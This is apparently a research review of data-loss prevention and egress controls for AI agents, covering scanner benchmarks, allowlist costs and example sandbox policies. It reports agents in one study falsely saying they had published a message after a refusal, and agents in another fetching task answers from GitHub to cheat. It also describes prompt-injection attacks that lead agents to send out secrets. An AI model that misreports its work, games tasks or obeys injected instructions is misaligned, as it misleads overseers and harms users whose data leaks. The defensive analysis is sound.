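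Network data loss prevention (DLP) needs a proxy that decrypts traffic, and some tool calls never pass through one. Nightfall, which sells DLP software, points out that an agent can exchange data with a local MCP server without using the network, so any check on that exchange has to run on the same machine.

### How DLP recognises private data

The simplest method is pattern matching. Microsoft describes detectors that search for keywords or use regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the form of a piece of text. A payment card detector, for example, can look for a number of the right length and then check its final digit, a test that nine out of ten random numbers fail. In *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat*, a paper for the SANS security training institute, Davis (2026) reports that most detection in enterprise DLP still relies on regular expressions or keywords, even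 though the products also use machine learning. A stricter variant, exact data match, compares outgoing text with an organisation's actual records.

Fingerprinting recognises known documents. *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai, 2013) explains that the software splits a confidential document into overlapping runs of words and converts each run into a hash, a short code calculated from the text. It does the same to outgoing text and raises an alarm if the two share enough hashes. A 100-word memo contains 98 runs of three words. Changing one word in the middle alters three of them, so 95 still match, but a complete rewrite may leave no matches.

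Standard text causes false alarms. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, an invitation to play poker shares a signature block with a confidential email, so a fingerprint of the whole email could match the invitation. To prevent this, they ignore runs of words that also appear in ordinary documents. They also let runs skip words, and sort the words in each run alphabetically, so that synonyms and changes in word order disrupt fewer matches. With three-word runs and up to two skips, the software must process about six times as many runs.

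Fingerprints suit forms and long documents better than short secrets. According to Microsoft's *Implement document fingerprinting*, a company can fingerprint a blank patent form and then detect completed copies. Microsoft requires the template to have at least 256 characters, which rules out fingerprinting a single password. Saving a file in a newer format can prevent a perfect match, so Microsoft also offers partial matching, with thresholds that the administrator has to tune.

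Entropy tests look for strings that seem random, as access keys usually do. They usually measure Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct character's share of the string. A string that repeats one letter scores 0 bits, and a string that uses 16 characters equally often scores 4. Typical access keys score between 4.5 and 5.5, according to Lan and colleagues. Short secrets score lower even when they are random. A 12-character password cannot score above log₂ 12, or about 3.6.

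Classifiers learn from examples of confidential and ordinary documents, so they can flag a document that nobody has listed. In 2013 Shapira and colleagues considered these classifiers prone to false alarms and unable to find a confidential paragraph inside a long harmless text. Developers can now ask a language model to judge the text instead.

### What *Silent Egress* tested

Lan and colleagues, whose unprotected agent leaked data in about 89% of runs overall, also tested several defences. They ran each defence 30 times with the same small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, against one form of the attack, which hid the instructions in the body of the web page. They deliberately chose a collection domain that no reasonable allowlist would include.

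| Defence | What it does | Runs with an attempt to send data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened system prompt | Tells the model to treat web content as data, not commands | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags | Mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened prompt and tags | Both of the above | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | Permits four domains | 100% | 0% |
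| Link heuristics | Block numerical addresses, certain domain endings and suspicious words in the path | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | Blocks addresses that contain words such as "secret" or "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | Blocks long values with entropy above 4.0 | 0% | 0% |
| All defences | | 0% | 0% |

Four very different controls each reduced leaks to zero, but the evidence behind those zeros varies a great deal.

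The allowlist had the clearest test, because the agent tried to send data in all 30 runs and the list blocked every attempt. The researchers had chosen a domain outside the list, so the attempts were almost certain to be blocked.

The link heuristics also faced real attempts in 25 of the 30 runs. However, one of the words they block, "collect", is in the path of the collection address in the paper's examples. If the test used the same path, the heuristics were bound to block it, and their success is little evidence that they would stop an attacker who gives the page an ordinary name.

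A filter that checks a finished request should not change how often the model tries to send one, yet the number of runs with an attempt fell from 30 to 7 with the keyword filter and to none with the entropy filter. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes encoded or reformatted the secret, so the keyword filter did not react. But a disguised request that passed the filter would have reached the collection server and counted as a leak, and there were no leaks. For the entropy filter, they suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when such monitoring is active, but as they describe the filter, the model has no way of knowing it is there. A difference in how the runs were set up or attempts were recorded could also explain the drop, but the researchers didn't test any of these explanations.

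The entropy filter therefore had no requests to block, and the keyword filter had seven. The paper's example key, `SECRET_API_KEY_12345`, is also a poor test of either filter. It contains two terms on the keyword filter's list, which real keys usually don't. It scores about 3.85 by the formula above, so the entropy filter would have let it through. The paper doesn't state whether the defence tests used that key.

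The prompt results are easier to interpret because every attempt became a leak. They are good evidence that a warning in the prompt was weak protection for this model. The experiment does not show how well DLP would protect a real agent. Splitting data across requests weakens any filter that inspects each request separately. Lan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing requests with one another and limiting the request rate per session, but they tested neither.

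### How well scanners find passwords and keys

Researchers have measured secret scanners more thoroughly than other kinds of DLP. These programs search for passwords and access keys, usually in source code, using the same patterns and entropy tests that a filter on outgoing traffic might use. The two relevant measures are precision, the share of a scanner's alerts that are real secrets, and recall, the share of real secrets it finds.

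Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, ran nine scanners on 818 public code repositories that contained 4,457 distinct secrets. Four of the nine show the range:

| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Secret Scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
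| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 0.3% | 67% |

No tool had both high precision and high recall. Most of the alerts from GitHub's scanner were correct, but it missed almost two-thirds of the secrets. Gitleaks found most of the secrets, but more than half of its alerts were false. SpectralOps produced about 324 alerts for every real one. People who receive that many false alarms tend to ignore the tool or switch it off, a problem known as alert fatigue. If a tool with the same precision blocked requests automatically, most of the requests it stopped would be legitimate.

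Loose patterns caused many of the errors. Some tools treated placeholders such as "testpassword" as real passwords, and one took part of a link to GitLab's documentation for an access token. Entropy did not reliably separate secrets from ordinary text. TruffleHog's calculation gave `ThisIsAReallyLongString` a slightly higher score than a random-looking mix of letters and digits. Tools missed secrets because they skipped certain file types or had no rule for a particular service's keys.

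The tools have changed since 2023, and the benchmark may overstate their performance. Its creators chose the repositories with 761 search patterns, so secrets of an unusual form are probably under-represented. Results were worse for database passwords, on which nine existing tools had precision below 50% and recall below 41%, according to *AssetHarvester* (2024). The paper's own tool, which looks for the database that each password opens, reached 92% precision and 90% recall. This suggests that context helps, although the comparison comes from the tool's developers.

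The more recent *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) examined the code that websites deliver to visitors, which is closer to live traffic. It tested nine scanners on 194 credentials from 113 web applications at one organisation. The best scanner that only read the delivered code found 36.6% of them. Gorijala's own tool, which also examines what the application does as it runs, found 77.8%. Even combined, the nine scanners missed 27 credentials (13.9%). Some secrets were encrypted in the delivered code, with the key beside them, and scanners that only read the code could not find those.

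Recall at other companies may be lower than even 77.8%. *SecretSifter* (2026), which describes a scanner for live web traffic, reports that the scanner's developers wrote some of its rules already knowing which kinds of credential the test environment contained. Its recall figures therefore describe performance only in that environment.

### Tests on agents

There is much less evidence from agents. For *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 120 workplace tasks each and reviewed all 600 records by hand. Half the tasks contained a trap. In one of these, a user asks the agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three blandly named files is a pay document that only managers and the personnel department may see.

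A simple content filter then searched the records for amounts of money and for terms about pay, finance and security incidents. It flagged 122 of the 304 violations (40% recall) and raised five false alarms on 296 harmless records. Wu and Gong stress that the filter does not represent commercial DLP, and they designed the tasks so that the content alone would not reveal the violation. Their system, which had complete information about the recipients and who was allowed to see each document, caught 267 violations.

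The same pay document is harmless in an email to the personnel department but a leak in an email to a supplier, so a filter that reads only the content can't tell the two apart. However, nobody in this study was attacking the agent, and a filter may do worse against someone trying to avoid it.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) accepts that DLP works when a leak has recognisable content, but argues that a hijacked agent may send data through a legitimate encrypted service. The defender should then ask whether the agent ought to have read the file or made the connection at all. In the Claude Cowork demonstration, fingerprinting might have recognised the confidential loan document. But Anthropic's models need to read a user's documents to work on them, so blocking private documents sent to Anthropic would have blocked much of Cowork's ordinary work. The defender still had to check whose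 account received the upload.

Vendors publish more impressive figures. Nightfall reports 95% precision for its own product and an "accuracy range" of 5% to 25% for older pattern-matching DLP. These are a seller's claims about itself and its competitors, and precision doesn't measure how many leaks a product misses.

A shared test would make such claims easier to compare. Waldrep's *I published my benchmark scores. Your turn* describes a public set of 151 test cases for tools that inspect traffic between agents and the network. When Waldrep wrote it, the scoreboard listed only Waldrep's own tool, Pipelock, because no other developer had submitted results.

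Independent tests of commercial DLP against compromised agents are hard to find. The available studies test scanners on code, simple filters on agents' mistakes, or prototypes on attacks that the prototypes' own developers wrote. None reliably estimates how many real leaks DLP would stop.

### Why rewording defeats exact matching

If a confidential memo reads "We will close the Leeds plant in June", an agent could leak it as "The company's Yorkshire factory shuts this summer". The two sentences share no run of three words, so a fingerprint would not match. They also contain no card number, access key or random-looking text.

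A language model can rephrase a document much faster than a person can, and at any length. It also does so without being asked to hide anything, because summarising is part of an agent's normal work. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy in language models, notes that measures based on shared words often miss paraphrases of private content.

Exact matching can fail even without much rewording. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) examined 200 samples of agents' output, 100 of which leaked something useful. Exact matching missed 12 of those leaks. In one of the 12, the output contained the approval phrase for a bank transfer but not the rest of the record. A rule for the phrase alone would have caught it, so what the software finds also depends on how a company divides its data into searchable pieces.

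One response is to compare meaning. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) converts texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts mean similar things. It uses them to check whether hostile text has influenced an agent's tool calls, but a filter could compare outgoing messages with private documents in the same way. One important paragraph has little effect on the embedding of a long document, but comparing one section at a time reduces that problem.

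Another response is to have a language model read the message. *AgentLeak* (2026) searches first for planted markers, then for known formats such as card numbers, and finally uses a model to check whether the text reveals private information in different words. On English test data, the model missed 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of harmless texts.

Because leaks are rare, most alerts would be false even at those rates. Suppose a company's agents send 10,000 messages a day and 10 of them leak data. A judge with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about nine of the leaks and also flag about 500 harmless messages. If the software blocked every flagged message, it would interrupt 5% of the agents' work. If people reviewed the flagged messages instead, they would find fewer than one real leak in every 50. A company can reduce this burden by using information-flow labels to select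 only messages from agents that have read both private data and untrusted content for judging.

### Where inspection helps

Data loss prevention (DLP) is most useful when nobody is disguising the data. An employee's agent may attach the wrong spreadsheet or paste a customer's card number into a public form. Pattern matching and fingerprints can catch many such mistakes, and the low false-alarm rate in Wu and Gong's test suggests that even a simple filter can be precise.

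Content inspection also works well for known credentials. An operator can search outgoing requests for the distinctive prefixes that some services put on their keys, or for the exact keys its agent can read. A match is almost certainly a real secret, and the search doesn't need the general randomness test that causes many of the scanners' false alarms. It will still miss a key that the agent has altered, so keeping the key out of the agent's reach is safer.

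A third use is detecting planted decoys, or honeytokens, which are fake credentials that no legitimate task needs. A decoy in an outgoing message is a sign that something is wrong, whatever the destination. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, put decoys in the text that the model could read and kept the real credentials in a separate store for the agent's tools. If an attacker takes one credential at random from m real ones and k decoys, the chance of detection is k/(m + k) × (1 − β), where β is the share of leaked decoys that the scanner misses. With two visible real keys, six decoys and a β of 1%, the chance is about 74%. It drops sharply if the surrounding text shows which keys are real.

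In tests on published attack prompts, a scan for decoys caught 30% of the attacks and raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. Decoys are therefore a poor main defence, but they can serve as an additional alarm with little disruption. To prevent a leak, the scan has to run before the message is sent.

Decoys can also be whole documents. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) describes files with hidden markers that an AI provider can detect when malware submits stolen files to its model. The tests produced no false positives. A thief can remove the markers by having a model paraphrase the text, but this damages the stolen copy, which matters less if the thief wants only the main facts.

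Limits on a whole session can catch leaks that look harmless one message at a time. Chauhan and Revankar built a monitor that estimates how much each reply reveals about a secret and adds up the estimates. They tested it on 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, in which the agent leaked a little at a time. The running total caught 90% of them, compared with 6% for the decoys, and caught them at the ninth turn on average.

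The monitor can't stop a theft completed in one or two turns, because each estimate is at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, and the monitor blocks a reply only when the total reaches 10. Chauhan and Revankar leave large single leaks to their other detectors. The total is also only an estimate, unlike the compression limit that Paxson and colleagues proposed for DNS. The prototype doesn't examine the contents of tool calls, where a compromised agent would put data bound for an outside server. Its developers call this a severe blind spot.

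An operator can set a cruder limit without estimating anything, by capping the number and length of an agent's requests. How much this helps depends on the task. In *Silent Egress*, the software fetched the page before the model began its summary, so allowing no further requests would have stopped the leak without affecting the work. A research agent might need 20 requests. If each address could contain 250 characters, the agent could still send up to 5,000 characters, enough for many passwords but not for a customer database. The operator also has to carry the count over when a session restarts, or an attacker can get a new allowance each time.

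## Can agents do useful work behind tight outbound rules?

The main objection to allowlists is that an agent confined to approved domains can't do its job. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models as coding agents under strict security rules and found that all of them solved fewer tasks at a higher price. However, most of the drop in success came from rules unrelated to the network.

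### What Boundary-Bench measured

The test, Boundary-Bench, adds restrictions to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands, such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. Each model worked through a coding tool such as Codex or Claude Code and tried each task three times at each of three levels:

- No limits: the agent has administrator ("root") rights, an open network and write access to every file.
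- No root: the agent loses its administrator rights, but its network and files stay open.
- Full policy: the agent also can't write outside a few working folders, has fewer privileges still, and can reach only a fixed list of 205 domains and the maker of its coding tool.

Nobody told the agents about the rules, and a refused request returned only an error.

Under the full policy, success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, depending on the model, and the average cost per task rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%. A larger drop in success did not necessarily mean a larger rise in cost. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose the most, from about $46 to $123 for one pass through the 89 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, while its cost rose by 21.4%.

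### How much of the loss comes from the network

Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the full policy. Six required the agent to write to a protected part of the system. Only the seventh was impossible because of the domain list alone. It required a particular file from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, and no approved domain had a copy.

The other 82 tasks give a fairer picture of what the rules cost when the work can still be done:

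| Policy | Solved | Ran out of time | Wrong solution | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| No root | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Full policy | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

Removing root access lowered the models' average success by 5.6 points. The rest of the full policy, including the domain list, lowered it by another 1.8 points. Some of that second drop may be chance, since four of the 12 models did slightly better under the full policy than with only root access removed. The pattern is similar when the impossible tasks are included, with average success falling from 73.7% to 61.4% without root access and to 59.4% under the full policy.

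Davidovich and colleagues tested the allowlist only on agents that had already lost root access. Those agents could no longer install software in the usual way, so some of them had less need for the blocked download sites. An agent with root access might therefore lose more than 1.8 points under an allowlist.

For 32 of the 82 tasks, the benchmark's own solution stopped working under the full policy, and Davidovich and colleagues had to write one that complied. According to their list of causes, the network rules contributed to 17 of the 32 failures, 11 in combination with other rules and six alone. In two of those six, the blocked step installed software that the task didn't need.

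Agents could often find what they needed on an approved domain. One task uses a package for R, a statistical programming language. In 31 of 36 attempts, the proxy blocked the agent's request to R's main package archive. Agents then tried other sites until they found the package in an approved Ubuntu repository.

### What workarounds cost

Blocked connections made up 5,250 of the 5,800 denials in the 2,051 runs with complete logs. That share overstates how many runs the network rules affected, because an agent that had one connection blocked usually had several blocked. About a quarter of the runs had any blocked connections, and those runs averaged 10.5. Davidovich and colleagues estimate that 62% of the blocked connections were repeat attempts to reach a destination the proxy had already refused. Some came from package installers, which retry automatically.

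The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the full policy. On the task that involved compiling a compiler, the model succeeded in 84% of runs under the policy, about as often as without it, but the median cost was 2.9 times as high. On the task that involved training an image-recognition program, success fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost tripled. Nearly all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building tools from source code or finding substitute data. These workarounds were a response to the whole policy, not only to the domain list.

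The agents almost never gave up early, so a blocked agent can keep spending money until it runs out of time. An operator who tightens the rules should also limit time and cost. Checking whether a task's standard solution still works can help predict where agents will struggle. On the 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the full policy, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50, it fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. Before an agent starts work, an operator can therefore rerun the known solutions to a few finished jobs under the proposed rules and fix whatever breaks.

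### A broad list is cheaper than a safe one

Boundary-Bench measured how much security rules hinder agents' work, not whether the rules stop attacks. That limit matters because its 205 allowed domains, adapted from the default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions, include the risky wildcard `*.amazonaws.com`. Two of the solutions that Davidovich and colleagues wrote download files from amazonaws.com, so an operator who removed the wildcard would close a leak but make those tasks harder. Allowing only the exact storage address would keep the downloads working but require more maintenance. The results are good evidence that coding agents can work behind a broad allowlist, but they do not show how much a narrow one would hinder them.

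A much smaller study, *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026), measured usefulness and harm on the same system. It gave an agent built on a local Gemma model 12 harmless tasks and 18 tasks with hidden hostile instructions, and ran each task twice. Half of the harmless tasks required the agent to upload something to an approved service. A "mediator" outside the sandbox could send these uploads for the agent.

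| Network rule | Harmless runs completed | Attack runs that leaked a secret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 24 | 6 of 36 |
| No network | 12 of 24 | 0 of 36 |
| Mediator checks the destination | 24 of 24 | 4 of 36 |
| Mediator also looks for exact lines from secret files | 24 of 24 | 2 of 36 |

With no network, the agent completed every local task but no uploads. The mediator allowed uploads again, but it also delivered secrets whenever the hidden instructions named the approved service. Both leaks in the last row got through because the agent sent the secret value without the rest of its line.

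In a further experiment, Singh and Srinivasa allowed the agent to send only one fixed public message. This blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads, because the agent had written the line break in a different form. After they made the rule accept the usual forms of a line break, both uploads worked and both attacks still failed. They ran each task only twice, so this is only a demonstration, but it suggests that some of the inconvenience blamed on strict rules comes from carelessly written ones, which are easier to fix. The experiment also gives a reason to check the logs, because after each refusal under the first version of the rule, the agent reported that it had published the message.

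### Research agents are harder to confine

A coding agent tends to return to the same few package sources and code hosts, but a research agent that compares 20 museums may need 20 unfamiliar domains. Approving only well-known sites would exclude many small museums, and approving every search result would let an attacker's page onto the allowlist.

Nobody appears to have published a test like Boundary-Bench for research agents. The nearest evidence is which features vendors remove from their strictest products. Lockdown Mode, for example, switches off Deep Research and agent mode, which suggests OpenAI did not find a way to keep them useful under rules that tight. The 1.8 points from Boundary-Bench should not be applied to research agents, because their tasks depend on the web far more than compiling a program does.

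### Why approval prompts do not solve the problem

The obvious compromise is to ask the user about each unlisted domain, but that works only if people read the question. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% by August 2026. Most of those prompts probably concerned safe commands, so a high rate does not prove that people were careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they do refuse when a question seems worth their time.

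The experiment that showed paid developers a clearly dangerous command gives better evidence of habituation. They refused it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran the test itself, but a drop that large is hard to explain away. Users also started a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips prompts altogether.

Approval prompts also tend to show the wrong information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of damage that agents did to people's files, found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 incident reports. It attributes 80 of these to automatic approval and 31 to prompts that didn't explain what would happen, with some overlap. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews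 with software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether rules that people write in advance do better. The study had 113 participants, none of whom worked in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or announcing a trip in public. One group approved every action, another relied on a model to handle the routine ones, and the third set its own rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

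The people who wrote rules blocked the least, about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for those who had to approve each action themselves and 54% for those with the automated reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when prompted, they approved 67% of the excessive actions. Yan added some participants to the rule-writing group late, without random assignment, and the actions came from an overeager assistant, not an attacker. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of choosing "ask" for every unfamiliar domain, since that only postpones the decision until the user is busy.

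For most agents, it is better to refuse the connection, let the agent continue, and collect the refusals for an administrator to review later. An automated reviewer can make some of the remaining decisions. In its first published tests, Claude Code's reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts. That is little interruption for the protection, but Anthropic both tuned and tested the reviewer. It also misses too many attempts to replace a fixed rule where the data is valuable.

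### Making the rules less expensive

Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. Several groups that run many agents have found ways to reduce that work.

The most detailed public design comes from a project with a different purpose. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained groups of agents on 147 kinds of task and needed to stop them from cheating by downloading the answers. They couldn't simply turn off the network, because some tasks needed packages or models from the web. Their egress proxy decrypts each request and compares it with an ordered list of rules, and it refuses anything that no rule allows. Four features would also help an operator who is worried about leaks:

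- A rule can specify the host, the path and the method (such as GET). Ready-made rules cover common package sources.
- A logging-only mode records what the rules would have blocked, without blocking it.
- The task's setup runs under one policy, and the agent's work runs under a stricter one. The proxy closes every connection from the setup stage before the agent's first command.
- A refusal comes back at once with the reason, so tools don't hang while they wait for an answer.

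The agents' behavior showed that the rules had to cover more than domain names. After Zarov and colleagues removed the solutions from the code history in one set of tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the code or the finished fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. A public source of Go packages could also supply later versions of the same code, so the researchers put rules that blocked the task's own code ahead of the rules that allowed packages. They were trying to stop information from coming in and report no test against data theft, but a compromised agent could search approved services just as persistently for a way to send data out.

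Logging-only mode helps an operator write a short list. In Boundary-Bench, five tasks accounted for more than half of all denials, and 48 of the 88 tasks with usable logs had five or fewer, so adding a few entries might prevent most denials. The operator should run this mode on material that isn't private, since it would also let an attack through, and should read the log before approving anything in it.

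A local mirror, a server inside the operator's network that holds copies of packages, reduces the number of outside domains an agent needs. The agent downloads from the mirror, and only the mirror contacts the public source. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection routed package requests to internal mirrors or fixed snapshots, cached web responses and logged each sandbox's requests while training its Beam model. A snapshot can also keep out poisoned packages. The malicious Nx packages were available for four hours, so a snapshot from the week before could not have contained them, though one taken during those hours would have preserved them.

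Keeping credentials outside the sandbox limits what a permitted connection can do. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a system for testing coding agents in which a relay adds the access key to the agent's requests and forwards them to the AI model. By default, the relay forwards only requests for the model's answers. The agent can't store files in the provider's account or use the provider's web search to get around the proxy. The same relay would have stopped the Claude Cowork leak. For other services, NVIDIA suggests a broker that issues short-lived credentials for one task at a time.

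### An example policy for a coding agent

Suppose a museum uses an agent to fix bugs in its ticketing website. The code is in a private GitHub repository, and the test database contains made-up customer records.

1. During setup, a script installs packages from a local snapshot. The sandbox contains no passwords or keys at this stage.
2. Before the agent starts, the proxy closes all open connections and switches to the stricter policy.
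3. The agent can reach the AI model through a relay that adds the key and forwards only requests for answers.
4. It can download packages from the snapshot, but not upload them.
5. It can read the ticketing repository and push changes to one branch there. The proxy holds the GitHub token, which doesn't work for any other repository and can't create new ones.
6. It can read two documentation sites, with GET requests to listed folders only.
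7. It has no DNS of its own. The proxy refuses every other destination, gives the reason and logs the attempt.
8. The session ends after a fixed time or cost. An administrator reviews the refusals once a week, and nobody can approve a domain in the middle of a session.

If a bug report contains hidden instructions to send the configuration file to an attacker's server, the proxy blocks the request because the server isn't on the allowlist. It also blocks the request if the instructions name a public GitHub page, since the token works only for the museum's repository. The agent could still copy the file into the code it proposes, where the museum's own developers would see it. That would be a minor problem in a private repository, but pushing to a public one would publish the file, so there the proxy should hold each push until it has searched the change for known keys and a person has read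 it.

The policy should interfere little with this agent's work, since agents in Boundary-Bench managed without access to most of the web. The snapshot would need an update whenever a fix required a newer package.

### An example policy for a research agent

Suppose a teacher wants the agent to compare school visits at 20 museums and choose one that fits the class budget, which is in a private spreadsheet with pupils' names and medical needs. The domains can't be listed in advance, but the work can be divided so that the agent never has private data and open web access at the same time.

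1. In the browsing stage, the agent receives only a short public question, such as which museums within an hour of Leeds offer school visits. It can't open the spreadsheet, email or any earlier conversation.
2. A separate tool fetches pages with GET requests and without logging in anywhere. It loads an address only if an independent index shows that it was already public.
3. The tool keeps copies, so a second look at a page doesn't contact the museum again.
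4. A blocklist and a minimum domain age filter out some hostile pages. The user doesn't see a prompt when either one blocks a page. The agent notes the gap and moves on.
5. When the browsing is finished, the software saves the pages and cuts off the network, including DNS.
6. Only then can the agent open the spreadsheet and run calculations. Its answer appears without outside images or automatic link previews.

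A hostile page could still contain false prices or instructions to recommend a particular museum, so the teacher should check the recommended museum's website. Instructions to send out the pupils' details would fail, because the agent receives those details only after it loses network access.

This setup is less convenient for the teacher. Pages published that morning may be missing from the index, the agent can't fill in a booking form, and a question that comes up in the last stage requires a new browsing session. If the software starts that session automatically, it must pass along only a museum's name from a fixed list, because a free-text question could leak the pupils' details.

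Some research can't be divided this way. An agent researching a patient's unusual diagnosis has to reveal something about it in its searches. The operator can keep the patient's name and records out of the browsing stage and send searches only to a provider the patient trusts. If even the topic is too sensitive to reveal, the agent should work from stored pages.
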